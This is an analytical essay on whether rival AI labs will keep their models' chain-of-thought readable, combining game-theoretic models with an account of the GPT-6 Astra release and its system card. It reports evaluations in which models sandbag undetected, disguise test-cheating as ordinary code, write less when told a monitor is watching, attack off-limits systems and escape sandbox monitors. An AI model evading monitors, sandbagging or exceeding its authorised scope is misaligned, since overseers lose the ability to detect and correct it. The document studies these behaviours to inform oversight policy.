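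In the prisoner's dilemma with *g* = 5, the condition becomes 2(1 − *d*^*L*) ≤ 4*d*^*L*, so *d*^*L* must be at least one third. Cooperation is sustainable with a detection lag of up to 10 months if *d* = 0.9, but only 4 months if *d* = 0.8. A larger prize shortens the maximum lag. If *g* were 10, a lab with *d* = 0.9 would cooperate only if it expected detection within 4 months.

A company with a more ordinary attitude to the future, say *d* = 0.99, could tolerate a lag of about nine years. Much of the danger therefore comes from labs believing the race will soon be decided. That belief is common. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Askell and colleagues warned that very fast progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game, in which companies have less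 reason to cooperate.

Detection is slowest for secret internal models. A lab can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and may never release it. The lab gains as soon as its staff start using the model, but rivals may have nothing to examine until it is released. If a lab used an unreadable model internally for eight months and rivals took another three to identify it as unreadable, the lag would be 11 months, and cooperation would fail even with *d* = 0.9. If rivals never found out, *d*^*L* would shrink to zero and the threat of retaliation would have no deterrent effect. A norm that covered only released models would therefore omit the cases where a lab has the least reason to comply.

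Labs cannot count on the press to tell them about a rival's design. According to 华尔街见闻, the report about Astra's design cited inside information and appeared only two days before the release. Regular, externally verified reports on architecture, like those Redwood Research has proposed, would let rivals find out sooner.

Detection matters less in the assurance game. With *g* = 2.5, the left side of the condition is negative, so the condition holds however long the lag is. A lab that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat, even in secret. But a lab still needs evidence about what its rival is building, or *p* may never reach two thirds.

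### From two labs to five

With more than two labs, each lab's decision whether to keep its models' reasoning readable may depend on how many others have already stopped. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices of this kind. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to act before that person does. The paper's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, no one would join the first person.

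The same thing can happen with five labs. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first lab abandons readable reasoning unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all five abandon it. If the second lab's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others are unchanged, the first lab still abandons it but nobody follows.

A lab with *g* above *v* + *h* has a threshold of 0. Any other lab abandons readable reasoning once enough rivals have done so that its losses exceed *v* + *h*, so a lab with loyal customers or a strong fear of accidents has a high threshold. The example suggests that the lab most worth persuading is the one that would follow first. Raising the last lab's threshold would achieve very little, because by then it would be the only one left.

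Granovetter warned against judging people's attitudes from what a group ends up doing. If all five labs abandoned readable reasoning, an observer might conclude that none of them valued it, although one would have kept it until all four rivals had given it up.

The stable case is also fragile. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, if any one of the other labs also abandons readable reasoning, the rest will follow. A lab can abandon it unintentionally, through ordinary improvements in pretraining. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko return to this sensitivity to small random changes as a possible reason why collective behaviour is hard to predict.

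### Collective action and AI races in earlier work

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that whether a group acts in its common interest depends heavily on its size. In a very small group, one member may gain so much from a shared benefit that it would provide it alone. In a large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so nobody contributes without coercion or some separate reward. In an intermediate group, such as an industry with a few big firms, no member would provide the benefit alone, but each notices what the others do. Olson held that theory could not predict in general whether such a group would succeed, though it would need at least tacit coordination.

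Frontier AI developers fit this middle group, which is one reason to think that neither success nor failure is certain. Olson added that whether members notice one another's contributions depends on their information as well as their number. A handful of labs that could not inspect one another's models would behave more like a large group.

Olson also distinguished between benefits that people can share without using them up and benefits that are fixed in amount. Readable reasoning involves both, because every lab can enjoy a lower risk of disaster at once, but a customer who moves to one lab leaves another. When firms compete over something fixed, a single holdout can take most of what the others gain by cooperating, so they usually need every firm to take part. Each firm therefore has an incentive to demand a lot in return for joining. Olson made an exception for a holdout whose costs rise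 steeply as it expands. A lab short of computing power would be in this position because it could not serve all its rivals' customers at once, so the rivals' loss, *c*, would be smaller.

The payoff table assumes that harm adds up, so that two abandonments do twice the damage of one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined a weakest-link case, where the group gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides, and a best-shot case, where only the largest contribution counts. He found that groups fall less far short of what they need in the weakest-link case than in the additive case, and further short in the best-shot case. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this order.

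If one lab's unreadable model could cause the whole disaster, readable reasoning would be close to a weakest-link good. The first lab to abandon it would do all the harm, 2*h*. With the same numbers, a lab would go first only if *g* were above *v* + 2*h* = 4, but it would follow once *c* was above *v* = 2. Labs would therefore be slower to abandon readable reasoning first and quicker to follow, and a gain of 3.5 would produce an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Research findings are closer to a best-shot good. If one lab discovers from its transcripts how models learn to deceive and publishes the result, all the others benefit, so each has less reason to do the work itself.

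#### Models of AI races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with a definite finish. Each team has a level of capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad to a team as a disaster.

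More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formula gives no risk of disaster for two teams and a 60% risk for five, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the risk. With two teams, it rises from zero to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know both capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety.

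This result is compatible with the repeated game, in which faster detection helps, because the two concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues studied what teams know about one another's capabilities, while the detection lag concerns whether a rival is keeping its word. A lab could try to get the benefit of faster detection without the danger by showing that its models' reasoning is readable while revealing as little as possible about how capable they are. This may be hard, because details of an architecture reveal something about both.

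Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of writers who see a race to the bottom and another who see a trust dilemma. Its own model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence produces four "worlds" that closely resemble the four cases here. As the harm from losing control increases, the states move from a forced race, through a world where they need to trust each other, towards one where both pause out of self-interest. The temptation to race also depends on the gap between the states, and is greatest when they are nearly level. When one is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races on, which is an uneven version of the case where one lab abandons readable reasoning and the other keeps it.

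*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The choice to keep reasoning readable has features of both, since it is a safe practice but giving it up may increase capability.

### Where the model is too simple

Labs disagree about *h*. Suppose *g* is 2.5 and Lab A puts *h* at 1, but Lab B puts it at 0.2. For B, *v* + *h* is 2.2, which is less than *g*, so B gains by abandoning first. A then follows. By their own estimates, B ends up with −0.4 and A with −2, when both could have had 2. Askell and colleagues noted that less cautious companies can make the problem worse in this way, because cautious ones expect to lose ground to them. However, a sceptical lab may still keep its reasoning readable if it expects retaliation. With *d* = 0.9, this threat would deter B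 as long as A could detect the change within 20 months.

A lab is also unsure how much it would gain by abandoning readable reasoning, and its rivals know even less. Suppose each lab's known gain is 2.5, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has privately found a method worth 5. A can then be at most 60% sure that B will keep its reasoning readable, which is less than the two thirds it needs, so A does best to abandon readable reasoning even if B has found nothing. But gains may turn out smaller than labs fear. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

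The hardest assumption to defend is that a lab either keeps its models' reasoning readable or abandons readability altogether. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that real cooperation comes in degrees, that companies may defect without meaning to, and that the line between defecting and complying may be unclear. If a lab's models lost 5% of their remaining monitorability with each release, 40% would be gone after ten releases. But if a rule defined defection as a drop of more than 10% between releases, the lab would never break it.

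In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki says monitorability can be lost for reasons other than changes of architecture. If he is right, retaliating against a rival whose monitorability declines would punish it for something it did not choose, and would reduce safety further. But doing nothing would let a lab present a deliberate change as an accident.

Permanent retaliation suits these conditions badly because one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good. Threatening to abandon readable reasoning for one year and then return to it would work nearly as well. It could still deter a lab with *d* = 0.9 at a lag of up to 8 months, compared with 10 under permanent retaliation. That assumes a lab can switch back, which might require retraining its model or going back to an older one.

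### Which game the labs are in

People who work on the problem mostly describe an assurance game. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says most frontier developers seem to value monitorability but may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that competitors will do the same. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) also calls it a coordination problem, and says the remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax, meaning what developers give up to keep their models monitorable. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it.

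These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer restraint by everyone to restraint by no one, so they would ask for coordination too. The two games differ in whether a lab would keep its AI's reasoning readable if it were confident that its rivals were doing the same, and no public statement can establish that.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending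 after each one.

Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and they did so no more often when it was 60%. The best predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last analyses in advance, and their preregistered hypotheses failed. The players were also individuals risking only their own payoff, whereas a lab's choice can harm others. Still, the results suggest that warnings about risk may do less to restrain a lab than evidence that its rivals are developing safely.

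The size of *g* is the best available guide to which game the labs are playing, and so far it favours the assurance game. The measured gains from latent reasoning are modest and come from small models, while developers get substantial private benefits from readable text. The Frontier Model Forum proposes a norm that developers should "all else equal" prefer not to train the reasoning to look nice. This also makes most sense in an assurance game, because a lab that expected a large gain could say that all else was no longer equal.

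The Astra release counts against this reading, but not decisively. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released the model despite acknowledging that it was substantially harder to monitor, which suggests that the risk to its reputation was not enough to stop it. But if the model became harder to monitor mainly because of general improvements, its release is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would deliberately abandon readable reasoning while its rivals kept it. An assurance game remains the better description of architecture changes that rivals can detect. Secret internal models are more worrying, because a lab may gain more from speeding up its own research than from a slightly better product, and its rivals may never find out.

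A large gain from latent reasoning in a frontier model would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A fall in *v* would do the same, even if no one invented anything new. If models did so much reasoning internally that the text was worth only 1 to its owner, *v* + *h* would be 2, and a gain of 2.5 would be enough for each lab to abandon readable reasoning even if the other kept it. A serious accident that labs traced to unreadable reasoning could have the opposite effect. If it raised their estimate of *h* from 1 to 2.5, with *v* still at 2, then *v* + *h* would be 4.5. That is more than the 4 a keeper stands to lose, so with *g* at 2.5 each lab would keep its reasoning readable whatever the other did.

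## The GPT-6 Astra release and how rivals responded

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. According to Fortune (2026), the technique is commercially appealing because it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, and many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. The technique also leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language.

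According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in reply on the Wednesday that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses had access at first, to give them time to deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day as the release, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

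Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Less than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor and could do more damage.

### What is known about the architecture

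Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post. OpenAI has confirmed a rough limit on Astra's depth but not how the model is built. The system card's monitorability section mentions "any architectural changes" but not recurrent depth specifically. OpenAI is "quite confident" that these changes do not explain why Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models.

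Outsiders still do not know whether Astra loops, and if so how many times, or how much efficiency OpenAI gained. Pachocki's figure is hard to use because it is relative to a model whose architecture OpenAI has not published.

Doubling opaque serial depth is a small change compared with the hundredfold increase that latent feedback allows, but in the toy example it was enough to finish the sum without writing anything. Doubling a real model's depth might also let it do some tasks without written reasoning, though harder ones might still require it.

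### The drop in monitorability

OpenAI used the tests from its 2025 monitorability study and a few newer ones. In each test, Astra performs a task and a monitor (here GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model) answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint and the monitor has to determine whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took or determine whether Astra cheated. OpenAI repeated the tests with monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

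OpenAI reports that monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse. The main reason is that Astra writes less. It more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs or writes nothing or almost nothing. When it reasons at greater length, most of the gap closes.

Some of the gap remains even when the two models write equal amounts. In tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions, a change OpenAI planted shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning read as though Astra had reached them independently. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

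Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted hints more often. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitors did better on Astra only because it hid this less skilfully.

#### Control over the reasoning text

OpenAI measured CoT controllability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A low score is better for oversight because a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

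When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control. Astra usually writes shorter reasoning than Sol, so its advantage in ordinary use may be larger than these figures suggest.

In one test, the model had to name the official who had a certain nickname while thinking about anything else. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly. A trivia question needs little reasoning, so this shows that Astra can control its reasoning text, but not that it can hide a long calculation. The test also depends on a model's willingness to follow odd instructions. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning deciding whether to comply.

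AISI tested Astra before release and found the same pattern. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without written working, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

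AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. Outsiders may have even less to read, since up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI normally gives users were missing in AISI's long cybersecurity tests.

#### Tests in which Astra tried to avoid detection

OpenAI also gave Astra secret instructions to misbehave and avoid being caught. In simulated sabotage tasks, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its chain of thought. A sensitive monitor designed for the test, with access to everything, caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

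The worst results concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. When asked, Astra could also make itself harder to monitor during a monitorability test, so a future model might be able to manipulate the scores developers use to judge whether monitoring works.

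In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack an off-limits system, and in some runs mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks, although nobody had told Astra to evade it. This is more troubling than if Astra had been following an instruction to hide, though OpenAI had ordered the attack itself. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

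### OpenAI's case for releasing it

Models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, as Mills observed, and OpenAI's argument for the release rests on this. It regards a model's own alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers and users intend, as the main protection against harm. Monitoring is an additional layer and a source of information for researchers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved much better than Sol:

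| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard or impossible task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

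OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company had extended misalignment monitoring from its own use of Astra to all external use in which the model operates tools, and that this takes a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI reported no sign of steganography, in which a model conceals useful reasoning inside text that looks unrelated. It called preserving chain-of-thought monitorability "a core goal of the research program", and said that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors.

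OpenAI's evidence on hidden codes comes mainly from a test that asked Astra to solve a secret maths problem while doing a software task. OpenAI chose problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning in text, and a monitor that saw everything detected the secret work every time. This is good evidence against a general ability to reason in hidden codes. But the monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths, which made the secret work easier to detect. A harmful plan could also depend on written reasoning that looks innocent. For example, an agent might write out how a company's login system works because its task requires it, but never write down the one further step of misusing it.

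#### How far better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring

The amount of misbehaviour that goes undetected depends on how often a model misbehaves and what share of it monitors miss. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90%, so ten cases go undetected. If Astra misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 80%, ten cases also go undetected. Halving the misbehaviour therefore makes up for at most a doubling of the share that monitors miss. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the same amount of remaining misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, so ten undetected cases from Astra could do more harm than ten from Sol.

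OpenAI's estimate of how often Astra misbehaves also depends partly on reading its reasoning, because OpenAI judged misalignment in the simulated coding tasks from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the fall from 73 flags to 34 could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If Astra in fact misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor must have missed more than half of the cases it would have caught in Sol. Missed cases seem unlikely to explain the whole fall, especially as Astra also did better on tests based on its actions.

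Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check misses any awareness that Astra didn't write down.

Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one test, against 36% for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how hard the model was thinking. Apollo had only three days to test it and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises when the instructions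 did not mention internet access. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access.

Together, the results support OpenAI's claim that Astra usually behaves better than Sol. They do not show that the improvement makes up for the weaker monitoring, particularly in rare cases where a model has a reason to hide what it is doing. OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not say what the limit was.

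### The critics' case

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, wrote before OpenAI had published the system card that the development, if the report was true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He recognised that Astra's recurrence appeared limited, but he mainly worried that OpenAI or a rival would keep adding to it until models did almost all their reasoning internally. He also said the breach investigation had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and that agents able to reason at length in private could have built a false account of events that was much harder to detect.

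Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, described the technique as a safety redline that OpenAI was about to cross. Hashim explains that even a small step alarmed some researchers because they wanted a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance, and they thought the first exception would weaken that norm however little it changed the model. A rule against any recurrence is easy to understand, but once a company has used some, people have to argue about how much is too much.

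Several people found the first reactions excessive. One researcher noted that looping a model is similar to adding more layers, which developers have done for years without breaking any norm. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, said he was not very worried by a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers. He was worried that this could lead gradually to models with many loops, but he disagreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was already useless.

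OpenAI's own staff also disagreed. Joshua Achiam argued that readable chains of thought were always too fragile to be a basis for long-term safety, and that coordinating the field around them was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is stronger in the short term, because OpenAI still gets much of its evidence about how its models behave from their chains of thought. Achiam's argument is a reason to develop other methods at the same time, which OpenAI says it is doing.

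The depth figure from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad news if true. After reading the clarification, he called it great news because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor, though he still urged companies to go no further. The figure restored some of the trust that an assurance game depends on, even though outsiders could not check it.

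### Disclosures about Claude and Gemini

Astra's control over its reasoning text looks less exceptional beside Anthropic's Claude models, which appear to have had considerably more of this control than OpenAI's models did before Astra. Astra has roughly caught up with them. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought, which might explain part of their control. If so, that mistake had already weakened monitoring of Claude before Astra's release.

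The results for Claude do not show a simple decline with each release. Anthropic's Mythos models usually control their reasoning better than its Opus models, which fits a link between control and capability. But with the standard prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had less control than the earlier Mythos Preview.

Google DeepMind's disclosure for Gemini 4 Argon instead reports a small experiment on the effects of training pressure. The experiment provides unusually direct causal evidence, but its figures do not measure how easy Argon itself is to monitor.

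These differences make it hard to say which company's models are easiest to monitor. Developers use different tests and prompts, and a model's score depends heavily on how long it reasons. The Astra system card's AISI results for maths without written working include no Claude or Gemini models. A competitor could not have determined from these documents whether OpenAI had fallen below the rest of the industry.

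### The trend across models

AISI's report on weakening monitorability, published on 2 December, is the broadest comparison so far. AISI had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. The December report's estimate for Astra's maths without written working is about 40 minutes. This is higher than the system card's estimate, but both are far above the figures for earlier models.

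The decline extended beyond OpenAI. In AISI's sandbox test, where the monitor saw only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs it did not refuse, or about one in six of all runs. 凤凰网 reports that the newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. That rate is lower than Mythos 5.2's but higher than those of earlier models. AISI did not say who made DERWENT.

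The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. It still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

These results make it less likely that Astra's architecture fully explains its drop in chain-of-thought monitorability, since models from at least one other company also became harder to oversee. But the sandbox test measured how well models hide their actions, which is a different skill from reasoning without text, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from recurrent depth.

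### Defection or erosion

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, who was then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out direct pressure on the reasoning and architecture changes as causes. Pachocki later described several causes. Models now do more of their work alongside people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the private reasoning. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

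This remains unsettled for two reasons. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models, and it was still investigating why. A general increase in capability also does not by itself explain the change in direction.

OpenAI also found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a chain of thought. Recurrent depth is designed to increase that ability, so if Astra uses it, the architecture could have raised controllability indirectly, even if it had no separate effect. OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models, identical except that only one has loops, and publishing the difference.

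OpenAI did much of what the 2025 position paper recommended. It measured monitorability, published a bad result in detail and explained why it was releasing the model anyway. The exception is architecture, since OpenAI has not said publicly whether it used recurrence or, if it did, why.

The evidence best supports a gradual erosion of readability, which OpenAI measured and chose to accept. OpenAI probably also took a small deliberate step towards opaque reasoning, given the detailed report and the lack of a denial. That step would count as a limited defection if rivals were still avoiding recurrence, but this is hard to tell because their architectures are mostly secret too. The step falls well short of abandoning readable reasoning, since Astra still needs written reasoning for hard problems, and monitors that see everything still catch most of its misbehaviour in tests.

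There is also no public evidence that rivals adopted recurrent depth in response. Three months is a short time to design and train a new frontier model, so the lack of evidence by December is a poor guide to what they will do next. Mythos 5.2 became better at avoiding a monitor of its actions, but nothing published links this to Astra, and it looks more like a parallel decline in monitorability than retaliation.

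### What the release cost OpenAI

The political reaction came within a week. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight. He also asked why it had deployed a model that was better at evading accountability so soon after the Hugging Face breach, and used the case to argue for mandatory independent audits. His description of Astra as more prone to deception went beyond the evidence, since OpenAI had found that Astra misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol.

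The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He cited the fall in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability and asked what standard of risk OpenAI had used to approve the release. He wanted OpenAI to reply by 17 September and to give technical information to three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were monitorable enough to be safe. His letter treated monitorability as a condition for keeping a product on sale, which the 2025 position paper had not done.

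It is hard to separate how much Astra's lower monitorability hurt OpenAI from how much the breach did. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on the same day, but his concern was Hugging Face. OpenAI's public response to the senators also focused on the breach, citing its investigation and published report. The letters brought scrutiny and a risk of regulation, but they did not force OpenAI to withdraw Astra. They reduced the gain from releasing a less monitorable model in the game between labs, but may not have eliminated it.

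Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI was prepared to hold back a finished model despite competition. However, the reason quoted by Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, was that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", which is a standard for behavior. OpenAI had still not said how unreadable a model's reasoning would have to become for it to withhold the model.

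## What a shared rule should forbid, require or measure

OpenAI's promise not to let monitoring degrade too far gives its rivals little to rely on because it states no limit. Developers making such a promise to one another would have to agree on its wording. They could agree to limit the architectures they build, stop rewarding the reasoning text, require a minimum level of monitorability, or merely disclose how readable their models' reasoning is.

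| Rule | Who has to comply | When it applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on architectures | Staff who design the model | Before training | Better pretraining or pressure on the text still makes reasoning harder to monitor |
| Ban on rewarding the reasoning text | Everyone who writes training tasks or reward code | During training | Developers break it by accident, and it leaves architecture alone |
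| Required level of monitorability | Staff who test the model and decide whether to use it | After training, before use | Tests miss unfamiliar behaviour, and staff want a finished model to pass |
| Duty to disclose | The company | When it starts using or selling the model | The company can publish a bad result and go ahead |

### Limits on architecture

A limit on architectures is the cheapest kind of rule for a developer to obey, because it applies before the company has paid for a training run. The rule could ban latent feedback or cap opaque serial depth. A cap requires an agreed way to measure that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined opaque serial depth in 2026, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns their definition into a specific measure for the architecture reports that Redwood wants companies to make.

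In mid-2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, started an online discussion called *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. One participant thought a ban on architectures with unbounded serial depth was feasible because they can be defined with mathematical precision. Another doubted that anyone could write enforceable rules for neuralese, training on the chain of thought and unmonitorable reasoning in general, because the terms are too vague. Both may be right, since serial depth is much easier to define than the other terms.

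Developers' safety arguments already depend on architecture. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. Anthropic relies instead on the weaker claim that if the text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated sequential reasoning about it beyond what fits in a single pass.

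Anthropic tested whether the model was using the exact wording of its reasoning as a private code by replacing its written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not. Anthropic also believes the model gains a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", because each filler token gives it another pass, but these passes allow almost no sequential reasoning. Latent feedback, which feeds the model's internal state back into it without turning it into text, would remove that limit. An overseer could then infer much less from a topic's absence from the text.

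The cap on depth also needs a number, because banning only loops would let a developer reach the same depth by adding layers. If the rule allowed each model twice the depth of the one before, the fifth successor could be 32 times as deep as the original. A fixed cap would avoid this, but developers would have to renegotiate it if they found a safe reason to build deeper models. No cap on depth would prevent the loss of readability that comes from better pretraining.

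### Bans on rewarding the reasoning text

OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on the CoT, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. As a recommendation this is clear enough, but rivals bound by it could argue about what counts as strong. A stricter version would require that the reward stay the same when only the reasoning changes. If *x* is the task, *c* the reasoning, *y* the output and *R* the reward, then for any other reasoning *c*′:

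*R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *c*′, *y*)

A developer can test whether the reward depends on a model's reasoning by taking a random sample of training attempts, altering only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests this test. A rule against such dependence would not cover the indirect pressure that rewarding the model's answers can put on its reasoning.

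#### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the example transcripts used to train the model. More seriously, a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office work, a small set of science and maths tasks, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

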